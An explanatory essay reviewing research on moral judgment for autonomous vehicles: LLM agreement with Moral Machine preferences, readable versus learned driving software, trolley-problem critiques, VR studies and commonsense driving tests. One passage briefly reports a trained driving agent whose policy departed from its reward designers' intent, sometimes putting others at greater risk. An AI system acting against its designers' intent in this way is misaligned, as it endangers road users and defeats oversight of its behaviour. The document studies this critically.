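More recently, Takemoto (2026) tested whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, already choose as people do. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, he gave up to 10,000 Moral Machine dilemmas to 75 versions of these models. He measured nine preferences, such as saving the young over the old or people over pets, and calculated how far each model's preferences were from the human average. A model ten times as large was about 21% closer. At that rate, a model would have to be roughly 1,000 times as large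 to halve the distance. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially the small ones. Nearly all of the models dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Matching average human preferences more closely does not always make a model better. Takemoto's nine preferences include sex, social status and physical fitness. If people on average favour those of high status, a model that ignores status will score as further from human judgment than one that copies the bias. Yet German law requires an AV to ignore personal characteristics in an unavoidable crash.

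The same problem affects blame. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that people and language models share a bias towards blaming driverless cars. An insurer that used such a model to assign fault would be unfair to AVs because the model reproduces people's bias.

It also matters whose choices the model matches. According to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), Japan had the weakest preference of 130 countries for saving the larger group, although its participants were still about 37 percentage points more likely to save that group than the smaller one. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model's answers can also depend on the language of the question.

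The survey also notes that models turn graded human preferences into nearly fixed ones. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also found that models in high-agreement families, such as GPT and Claude 4.5, were overconfident. This may not matter in a single case, because an AV has to choose one path whether 55% or 95% of people favour it. But developers who use an overconfident model to find out which choices are contested would miss the cases that most need public discussion.

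### Readable weights or end-to-end learning

Dubljević, like Gros and colleagues, wants the moral part of an AV's software to be explicit, partly so that investigators can trace bad decisions. Gros and colleagues prefer a hybrid, in which neural networks interpret the sensor data and a readable goal function ranks the options. They argue that a company can't easily explain a purely learned system's decision in court, or remove the effect of bad training data without disturbing everything else the system has learned.

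The industry is using more learned software. The British company Wayve trains software to drive directly from sensor data, an approach known as end-to-end learning. Waymo also relies more on large learned models than it used to, but keeps its separate checking layer. These companies have a good practical reason to use learning, since engineers cannot list every situation on the road and a handwritten formula omits whatever its authors forgot.

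Because the Dutch goal function's weights were readable, it was possible to see that it ranked a death as better than driving through a bus lane. The same ranking in a large neural network could go unnoticed until a vehicle acted on it.

A learned model doesn't have to be completely opaque, however. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a very small neural network that predicts 77% of Moral Machine choices, and measured how much each type of character affected its decisions. Adding a pregnant woman to a group raised the network's preference for saving that group by about 12 percentage points, while adding a criminal lowered it by 10 and a homeless person by 4. They also traced the bias against criminals mostly to the first of the network's two layers and suggested correcting it there.

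Correcting a network's moral ranking may be harder than finding it. Goel and colleagues identified 45 neurons that seemed to carry the ranking, but switching them off reduced the network's agreement with it only from 92.1% to 90.8%, so most of the information was evidently available elsewhere. This network also had an easy task, since it received a list of who was on each side. An end-to-end driving system starts from camera images, which contain no "criminal" label for an inspector to look for.

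Considering the reward and the policy separately resolves part of the disagreement. A company could train an opaque policy on a readable reward, and a regulator could argue about the reward's weights without understanding the network. But the policy may not behave as the reward's designers intended, as with the agent whose ethical mode sometimes put others at greater risk.

Regulators therefore need to test how the car drives as well as read the formula. They could show the software two versions of a scene that differ only in a pedestrian's apparent age or wealth, and ask the company to explain any difference in how the car drives. The company could easily justify slowing down for a child, but not giving a well-dressed adult more room than a shabbily dressed one.

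A checking layer like Waymo's can stop a learned planner from breaking a fixed limit, but it doesn't determine how long the car waits behind a cyclist when waiting and passing are both within the limits. The planner makes that choice, so regulators should include plenty of slow cyclists in their tests.

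## Whether driving is a good test of theories of moral judgment

Engineers who train a vehicle on people's moral choices depend on psychologists to describe those choices correctly. Psychologists can also study traffic to test whether a theory such as the ADC model is true. They could equally study offices, hospitals or families, so they should have a reason to choose traffic.

A good domain for testing a theory of moral judgment lets researchers change one input while keeping the others fixed, and produces results that could show the theory to be wrong. The situations also have to be realistic enough for people to judge them as they would in life, and the results should hold in other domains. Driving offers good control and unusually precise predictions, but realism and wider relevance are harder to achieve.

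### Control and precise predictions

On real roads, the moral inputs tend to occur together, since drunk drivers also break more rules and have more crashes. An experimenter can separate them by inventing a drunk driver who stops at every light and gets home without hurting anyone. NC State's *To Help Autonomous Vehicles Make Moral Decisions, Researchers Ditch the ‘Trolley Problem’* describes seven driving scenarios that separate the inputs in this way.

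Character is the hardest input to isolate, because inconsiderate driving such as tailgating is also dangerous and may be illegal. Using sound to convey character could partly solve this. For example, two drivers could wait behind the same cyclist at the same distance, one humming along to the radio and the other swearing at the cyclist. Their path, risk and compliance with the law would be identical. But this wouldn't work for an AV with nobody inside.

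Driving allows finer tests of theories of moral judgment than most situations in an office would, because so much of it can be measured. A car can exceed the speed limit by 1 km/h or by 40, and pass a cyclist at 50 cm or 150 cm. If people care about rule-breaking for its own sake, their moral ratings should drop more between 50 and 51 km/h in a 50 km/h zone than between 49 and 50. If they care only about danger, their ratings should fall smoothly as speed increases, with no extra drop at the limit.

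The ADC experiments on traffic have not used this advantage, since they compare only a good and a bad version of each input. Even so, one of their predictions failed when ethicists who read the scenes preferred the drivers who broke the rules, so driving scenes can evidently produce results that a theory's supporters did not expect.

### The trolley problem

Much of the research on the ethics of AVs starts from an older test, the trolley problem. Cecchini and colleagues cite a review of 238 articles on AV ethics, more than half of which mentioned the problem.

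In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot described the driver of a trolley whose brakes have failed. Five workmen are on the track ahead, and one is on the only other track. Most people think the driver may steer towards the one. Foot compared this driver with a surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Most people think the surgeon may not do this, although the numbers are the same.

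Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, sets out Foot's explanation. The trolley driver will kill somebody either way, and the duty not to kill five is stronger than the duty not to kill one. The surgeon has to choose between killing one person and letting five die, and Foot held that killing is worse. In the footbridge version, which Judith Jarvis Thomson later made famous, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people say they would not push him.

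These cases are good tests of whether people care only about the number of deaths. Each sets five lives against one, so if only the number mattered to people, they would give the same answer every time. Their answers vary, so they must also care about how the deaths come about. But the cases cannot test the agent part of the ADC model, because none of them mentions whether the person who decides is kind or cruel.

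### Forty million choices about crashes

The Moral Machine experiment, published in 2018, adapted the trolley problem to driverless cars. Visitors to a website saw simple overhead drawings of 13 unavoidable crashes and chose whether an AV should stay on course or swerve. The researchers varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether the potential victims were human. They collected 39.61 million decisions. According to Gibea and Uszkai, these came from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

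Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) summarise the results in *How does the method change what we measure?*. Visitors most strongly preferred saving humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and younger people over older ones. They also tended to favour people obeying the law, people of higher status, the physically fit, women, and pedestrians over passengers. They slightly preferred to leave the car on its course. The researchers sorted the countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters with somewhat different preferences.

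Critics object that an AV usually has more than two options and never knows exactly what will happen. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* notes that the experiment's designers agreed it was unrealistic to assume perfect recognition of the characters and certainty about deaths, but said they needed both assumptions to keep the project manageable.

Cecchini and colleagues object that the dilemmas are also unrealistic in other ways. An experiment should resemble everyday situations, get participants to take the task seriously, and make them use the mental processes they would use in life. They argue that trolley cases meet all three standards poorly. Some people find the cases funny, and choosing between an old woman and a baby on a screen can feel like a video game.

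The lack of character matters most for the ADC model. The Moral Machine varied many personal traits, but only those of the potential victims. It also varied obedience to the law, but only by the pedestrians. The vehicle had no motive and could only swerve or stay. In ADC terms, the experiment is almost entirely about consequences, so even 40 million answers cannot show how much a driver's character counts.

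It also asked people which outcome they would choose, which is not quite a moral judgment. Someone may choose to save an athlete without thinking it would be wrong to save the other person. The huge sample makes random error tiny, but it can't correct a mismatch between the question and the theory. The sample is much more useful for testing whether people everywhere share the same preferences, which small laboratory experiments can hardly do.

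### What simplified cases can isolate

Keeling thinks that critics of trolley cases expect the wrong thing from them. He compares the cases to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure and volume to its quantity and temperature. The law describes particles that take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, but the law works well for many real gases. Similarly, a dilemma that no car will ever face can show that some feature of an action matters morally.

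Keeling gives an example closer to traffic, in which a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If an AV brakes, the crowd will die. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, only the motorcyclist will die. Keeling assumes that braking is morally permissible, and concludes that causing the least harm can't be all that matters. He directs this at Julian De Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez, who had written that the main safety goal of any driver is to avoid harm. But a main safety goal need not be the only thing that matters, so the example refutes a stronger claim than they made.

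Keeling also answers the complaint that trolley cases assume certain outcomes. A planner that weighs outcomes by their probability still needs a moral value for each outcome, and trolley cases help to settle those values. This answer is good but limited. Krügel and Uhl's experiments give it some support, because people divided a 1% risk among road workers much as they divided certain death on the trolley tracks.

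However, engineers know roughly when a real gas departs from the ideal law, for example at very high pressure, and can correct for it, but nobody has a similar correction for moral judgments. The difference between killing and letting die may matter a great deal in the surgeon's case but hardly arise for a car, which is already moving and will usually hit whoever it fails to avoid. Keeling accepts that trolley cases can't fully settle how AVs should behave.

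The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that AVs will face such dilemmas. Keeling reports his argument that a car travelling slowly enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to be in a trolley case, while one travelling much faster is unlikely to have enough control to carry out the choice. Himmelreich would prefer to study ordinary situations. Gibea and Uszkai quote his examples, which include approaching a crossing with limited visibility and turning left across oncoming traffic.

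Davnall (2019) goes further, arguing in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving in a trolley-style situation, given the car's limited information and how tyres grip the road. If she is right, participants in the Moral Machine experiment considered swerves that a well-designed AV would not make. Her conclusion is about dilemmas, and is less helpful when the next lane is empty and a fast-moving car has room to steer round an obstacle but not to stop.

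Keeling's defence still holds despite these objections, because it does not depend on the dilemmas happening. It supports using them to discover that something matters, but to learn how much it matters at a crossing, researchers have to ask about crossings. They also need ordinary situations to study inputs that trolley cases leave out, such as impatience and minor rule-breaking. These situations can be just as tightly controlled, since an experimenter can change one detail of a left turn as easily as one detail of a trolley track.

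Everyday choices can also lead to dramatic ones. In an example from NC State's release, someone drives 20 mph over the limit, runs a red light, and then has to choose between a collision and swerving into traffic. Even *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, which used trolley-style dilemmas, recommends that future studies look at more practical questions, such as how aggressively an AV should drive in heavy traffic and whether it should speed up for a passenger who has a connection to catch.

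### Headsets, deadlines and a third option

A more realistic presentation can change people's answers greatly. In the second study in *Virtual Morality*, only 10% of participants who read the footbridge dilemma thought it acceptable to push the man, but 63% of those who experienced it in virtual reality pushed him. The table adds results from other experiments described in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025), a review of 29 papers. It shows how many people chose or approved of sacrificing one person to save more.

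| Experiment | Text | Virtual reality |
|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, *Virtual Morality* | 10% | 63% |
| Footbridge, with a pushing movement | 18% | 53% |
| Footbridge, comparing people's reasons | 31% | 43% |
| Footbridge, with a device that simulates touch | 41% | 54% |
| Trolley, same 40 people in both formats | 76% | 95% |
| Trolley, separate groups | 77% | 82% |

The gap is consistently in the same direction, but its size ranges from 5 to 53 percentage points. In *Virtual Morality*, only 10% of the people who read the dilemma approved of pushing the man, and only 10% said they would push him. The difference appeared between reading about the push and performing it in a headset, so both the medium and the task changed. The result therefore doesn't quite show that people approve of one thing and do another.

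Judgments about driving dilemmas seem less sensitive to the medium. Sütfeld and colleagues showed people two obstacles in the road and asked which to spare. In the first study, 85 participants judged both text versions and 3D scenes, some on a monitor and others in a headset. In the second, 93 participants used only headsets and had either about four seconds or less than two to choose. Across the conditions, participants spared children about 90% of the time and elderly people about 10%. In one clear exception, participants in the second study valued elderly people more highly in the 3D scenes than in text.

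This is encouraging for driving as a test of moral theories. Sütfeld and colleagues point out that traffic dilemmas mostly ask people to compare victims, whereas in the footbridge dilemma a strong rule against pushing someone to his death conflicts with saving more lives. But the medium made a large difference in the ordinary traffic scenes, where ethicists favoured rule-breakers in text and rule-keepers on video. Choices between victims may be more stable than judgments of how someone drove.

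People wearing a headset also don't risk their lives as a real driver would. Pucci and Gagliardi describe one study in which about 70% of participants were willing to sacrifice themselves for five to seven pedestrians, and another, with only 15 participants, in which nobody sacrificed themselves. Because the deaths were virtual, the 70% is weak evidence of what people would do on a mountain road.

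Time pressure adds realism, but it can hide the moral choice. In a simulator study in the same review, 32 drivers had two seconds to react. When they had to hit either five pedestrians or one, only 43% hit the one. When the alternative to hitting five people was an empty path, still only 62.5% took it. The rest were presumably not making a moral choice, but ran out of time or didn't see the path, since eye-tracking showed that drivers glanced less to the left and right at the critical moment. If the drivers were evenly split between the two situations, the difference between 43% and 62.5% is about three people and could easily be chance.

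*Trolleys, crashes, and perception* used a much gentler deadline. Its 406 participants each considered eight crashes, and some had at most 15 seconds for each. The limit made them more likely to prefer swerving. But people in a pretest had taken 15.5 seconds on average without a limit, and at least 97% of the possible answers in the main survey arrived in time, so the result reflects slightly hurried reading more than split-second decisions.

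The same survey let people answer that they had no preference, and 18.9% of answers did so, while 62.5% favoured swerving and 18.6% favoured continuing. Without the third option, support for swerving could have been anywhere from 62.5% to 81.4%, depending on how the undecided people chose. The majority would still have favoured swerving, but a designer using the forced choices as weights could have badly overestimated its strength. Having no preference is also different from wanting another manoeuvre, such as braking, which people can choose only if it is offered, as it was in the experiments by Meder and colleagues.

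### Judging the same crash without a human driver

Results about human drivers are useful for AVs only if people judge the two in similar ways. Mayer and colleagues tested this with 360 participants and then with 755 more. In their scenarios, a vehicle could either hit an obstacle and kill the person inside or drive on and kill one, two or five pedestrians. Some participants read that a person was driving, and others read that the car drove itself. They rated what the driver or the car had done from 1 (very reprehensible) to 6 (very justifiable).

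People judged the human driver more favourably than the AV, whatever either did. The average ratings were 3.64 for the human and 3.18 for the AV in the first experiment, and 3.39 and 2.86 in the second. The second experiment also included a car with an intelligent driving system called "Alina", which scored 3.11, so giving the car a name and some intelligence closed almost half of the gap.

The number of lives at stake had a similar effect on ratings of human drivers and AVs. In the second experiment, when the vehicle killed the person inside, saving five pedestrians instead of one raised the rating by 0.39 points for the human and 0.47 for the unnamed AV. The first experiment had suggested that people give human drivers extra credit for self-sacrifice, but the second, larger experiment did not confirm this.

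If people rate everything an AV does half a point lower than the same action by a human driver, the order of the AV's options stays the same, and a planner only needs the order. This is some reason to think that weights measured with human drivers could carry over to AVs. But Mayer and colleagues varied only who died and how many. They did not test whether rule-keeping or considerate driving counts as much for an AV as for a human driver, and because somebody died in every scenario, it is unclear whether people would also give a lower rating to an AV that hurt no one.

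The double standard poses a different problem for the ADC model. The deeds and outcomes were the same, so under the model the difference must come from the agent, but the unnamed car was no crueller than Alina. Either the agent input covers more than character and intentions, such as whether the driver seems to have a mind, or the model needs another input. Its supporters could choose either, but the next experiment would test the model only if they chose beforehand.

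### Character, conventions and drivers' own choices

The most obvious objection to testing the ADC model with AVs is that a vehicle has no character, and Gibea and Uszkai agree that it has none. In the Aristotelian view they adopt, a virtuous person does the right thing for the right reasons, and an AV that has learned patterns from data has no reasons of its own.

This objection is weaker than it looks for psychology, because the ADC model describes how observers judge, and observers may see character where there is none. Cecchini and colleagues cite evidence that people attribute traits such as dishonesty and cowardice to AI systems, though less than to humans. They also mention a small simulator study in which trust in an AV varied with how aggressively it drove. Researchers would still need to check that participants had noticed a difference in character between vehicles. Otherwise, they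 could not interpret a failure to find an effect.

Another objection is that many traffic rules are mere conventions. Gibea and Uszkai describe a road in Bucharest where three lanes become four. Drivers queuing to turn right resented those who came up the next lane and cut across into the new one, although no rule gave either group priority. After several years, the authorities put up a barrier that kept the queue in its lane and let the other drivers merge freely. The manoeuvre that had looked like queue-jumping was now the intended route, so an experimenter who filmed it would have to label it a bad deed before the barrier went up and a good one afterwards.

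This makes driving a poor place to study "the deed" as a single thing. We may learn little about lying or breaking a promise from the effect of ignoring a lane arrow, and the same arrow may matter more in one city than in another. But the mixture of traffic rules is also useful, because some mainly settle who goes first, while others, such as stopping for a school bus, protect people from serious harm. If people condemn both kinds of breach equally when nobody is in danger, that supports a separate role for deeds. If they condemn only breaches of the protective rules, dyadic morality becomes more plausible.

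Onlookers may also judge a manoeuvre differently from the people who have to perform it. This is not much of a problem for the ADC model, which was always a theory of judgments. Drivers' choices would test a theory of action. Gros and colleagues deliberately asked people what an AV should do, not what they would do themselves, and chose animations over headsets so that nobody would feel like the driver or the pedestrian.

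That seems the right perspective for a vehicle, which doesn't panic and has no life of its own to protect. But onlookers don't have to sit in the car, so they may want an AV to wait behind every cyclist, then find the ride unbearable when they are late for work. A survey that put the same question to people as onlookers, passengers and cyclists would show how much their answers differ. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* found no effect from changing the viewpoint in its crash drawings, but in an earlier virtual reality study, people who saw the scene as pedestrians were more protective of themselves.

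### A colleague who takes amphetamines

Testing the ADC model outside traffic helps to show which results are specific to driving. In *Cooperative behavior in the workplace*, 1,349 employed people in Germany each read one version of a story about Alexandra, whose company is in financial difficulty and needs new ideas. Depending on the version, she is known to be lazy or dedicated, she takes a small dose of illegal amphetamine or reads the relevant documents before a group session, and her group's ideas turn out better or worse than those of the other groups. Participants rated how morally acceptable her conduct was, from 1 to 10.

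All three inputs moved the ratings in the predicted direction. The good deed raised them by 3.14 points on average, the good outcome by about 1.27 and good character by only 0.51. (The printed table seems to swap the mean and the standard deviation for bad outcomes. Putting them back gives the 1.27, and also matches the overall average.)

The effect of a good deed also depended heavily on the other inputs. The fitted model gives these ratings:

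| | Took the drug | Read the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy, worse ideas | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Dedicated, worse ideas | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| Lazy, better ideas | 2.7 | 6.5 |
| Dedicated, better ideas | 2.8 | 7.5 |

In the office scenario, once Alexandra had taken the drug, almost nothing else about her affected how people judged her. In the films of ordinary traffic, character was by far the strongest influence. The same three inputs affected judgments in both settings, but their relative weights differed.

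The strength of the cues could explain much of this. Laziness is a mild fault compared with abusing a child, and taking an illegal drug at work may seem much worse than running a red light. If so, the experiments measured how bad each example seemed, not how much people care about character or deeds in general. To compare the two domains, researchers would need people to rate each fault separately, then choose a traffic offence and an office offence rated equally bad. Without that step, more data from either domain would not solve the problem.

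The workplace study drew its participants from a panel recruited to represent the German population, a broader sample than the philosophers, ethicists and students in the traffic studies. But it used only one story, so the weights might change again if the story were about a colleague who steals or lies.

Participants also said whether they would want to work with Alexandra. Their answers correlated strongly with their moral ratings (0.70), but the outcome affected willingness to work with her more than it affected moral judgment. Better ideas raised willingness by 1.86 points and moral acceptability by 1.27. Even when she had taken the drug, participants who judged her equally acceptable were somewhat more willing to have her on the team if her results were good.

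Similarly, people might disapprove of an AV fleet that rolls through stop signs but still use it because it is quick and rarely crashes. Traffic researchers could easily add a question about whether participants would ride in the vehicle, or cycle in front of it, and should not assume that the answer will match the moral rating.

### Testing a theory and guiding a vehicle

An experiment can test a psychological theory well without showing how an AV should drive. The Moral Machine's finding that people tend to save those of higher status is a legitimate discovery about human bias, but no planner should copy that bias. Similarly, a scenario with an abusive parent at the wheel helps to show that character matters in moral judgment, but not how much weight an AV's planner should give to looking impatient.

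Conversely, a company could use a formula that reliably predicts which manoeuvres will anger cyclists, even if psychologists later found that the mind does not evaluate agents, deeds and consequences separately. The company would need accurate predictions for the streets where its vehicles drive, whereas a psychologist wants to know why the predictions work and whether they also hold in offices and hospitals.

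Researchers have sometimes moved from one purpose to the other too quickly. Keeling (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, criticised an earlier paper by Sütfeld and colleagues for this. In his account, they argued that the dependence of moral judgments on context is a good reason to program AVs to follow human judgments that take context into account. This dependence is at least as much a reason for caution, because a judgment that changes with the setting may reflect something important in the setting or only how the experimenter presented it.

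In their 2019 paper, Sütfeld and colleagues describe a more modest purpose for such studies. They write that the findings can inform the debate, show where intuitions conflict with moral theories and regulations, and supply starting values for formal models, but aren't a blueprint for vehicles.

In *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, De Freitas and colleagues propose a different use of invented situations. A person who passes a driving test is presumed to have enough common sense to behave ethically in situations the test did not cover. They argue that the same should probably not be presumed of AVs, and that authorities should test an AV's common sense as well as its knowledge of the road rules. The tests would use situations that keep the diagnostic purpose of the old dilemmas but change their premises.

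Such a test might check whether an AV slows down when a ball rolls out between parked cars, or obeys a police officer who waves it through a red light. The examiner wouldn't need to know how the software weighs different considerations, or which theory of moral judgment is true. This is a much more practical way to find dangerous vehicles than asking the public whom an AV should hit. But it doesn't test the ADC model, because an AV's behavior in an exam isn't evidence of how people make moral judgments.

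Somebody would still have to decide which answers count as passing. Almost everyone would agree about the ball, but even the experts disagreed about the cyclist and the double yellow line. Psychologists could help, without supplying any weights, by showing each proposed situation to drivers, cyclists and pedestrians before it goes into the exam. If nearly all of them agree on what a sensible driver would do, and the law permits it, the examiner can mark an AV right or wrong. If they are evenly divided, the examiner would only be enforcing one side's opinion.
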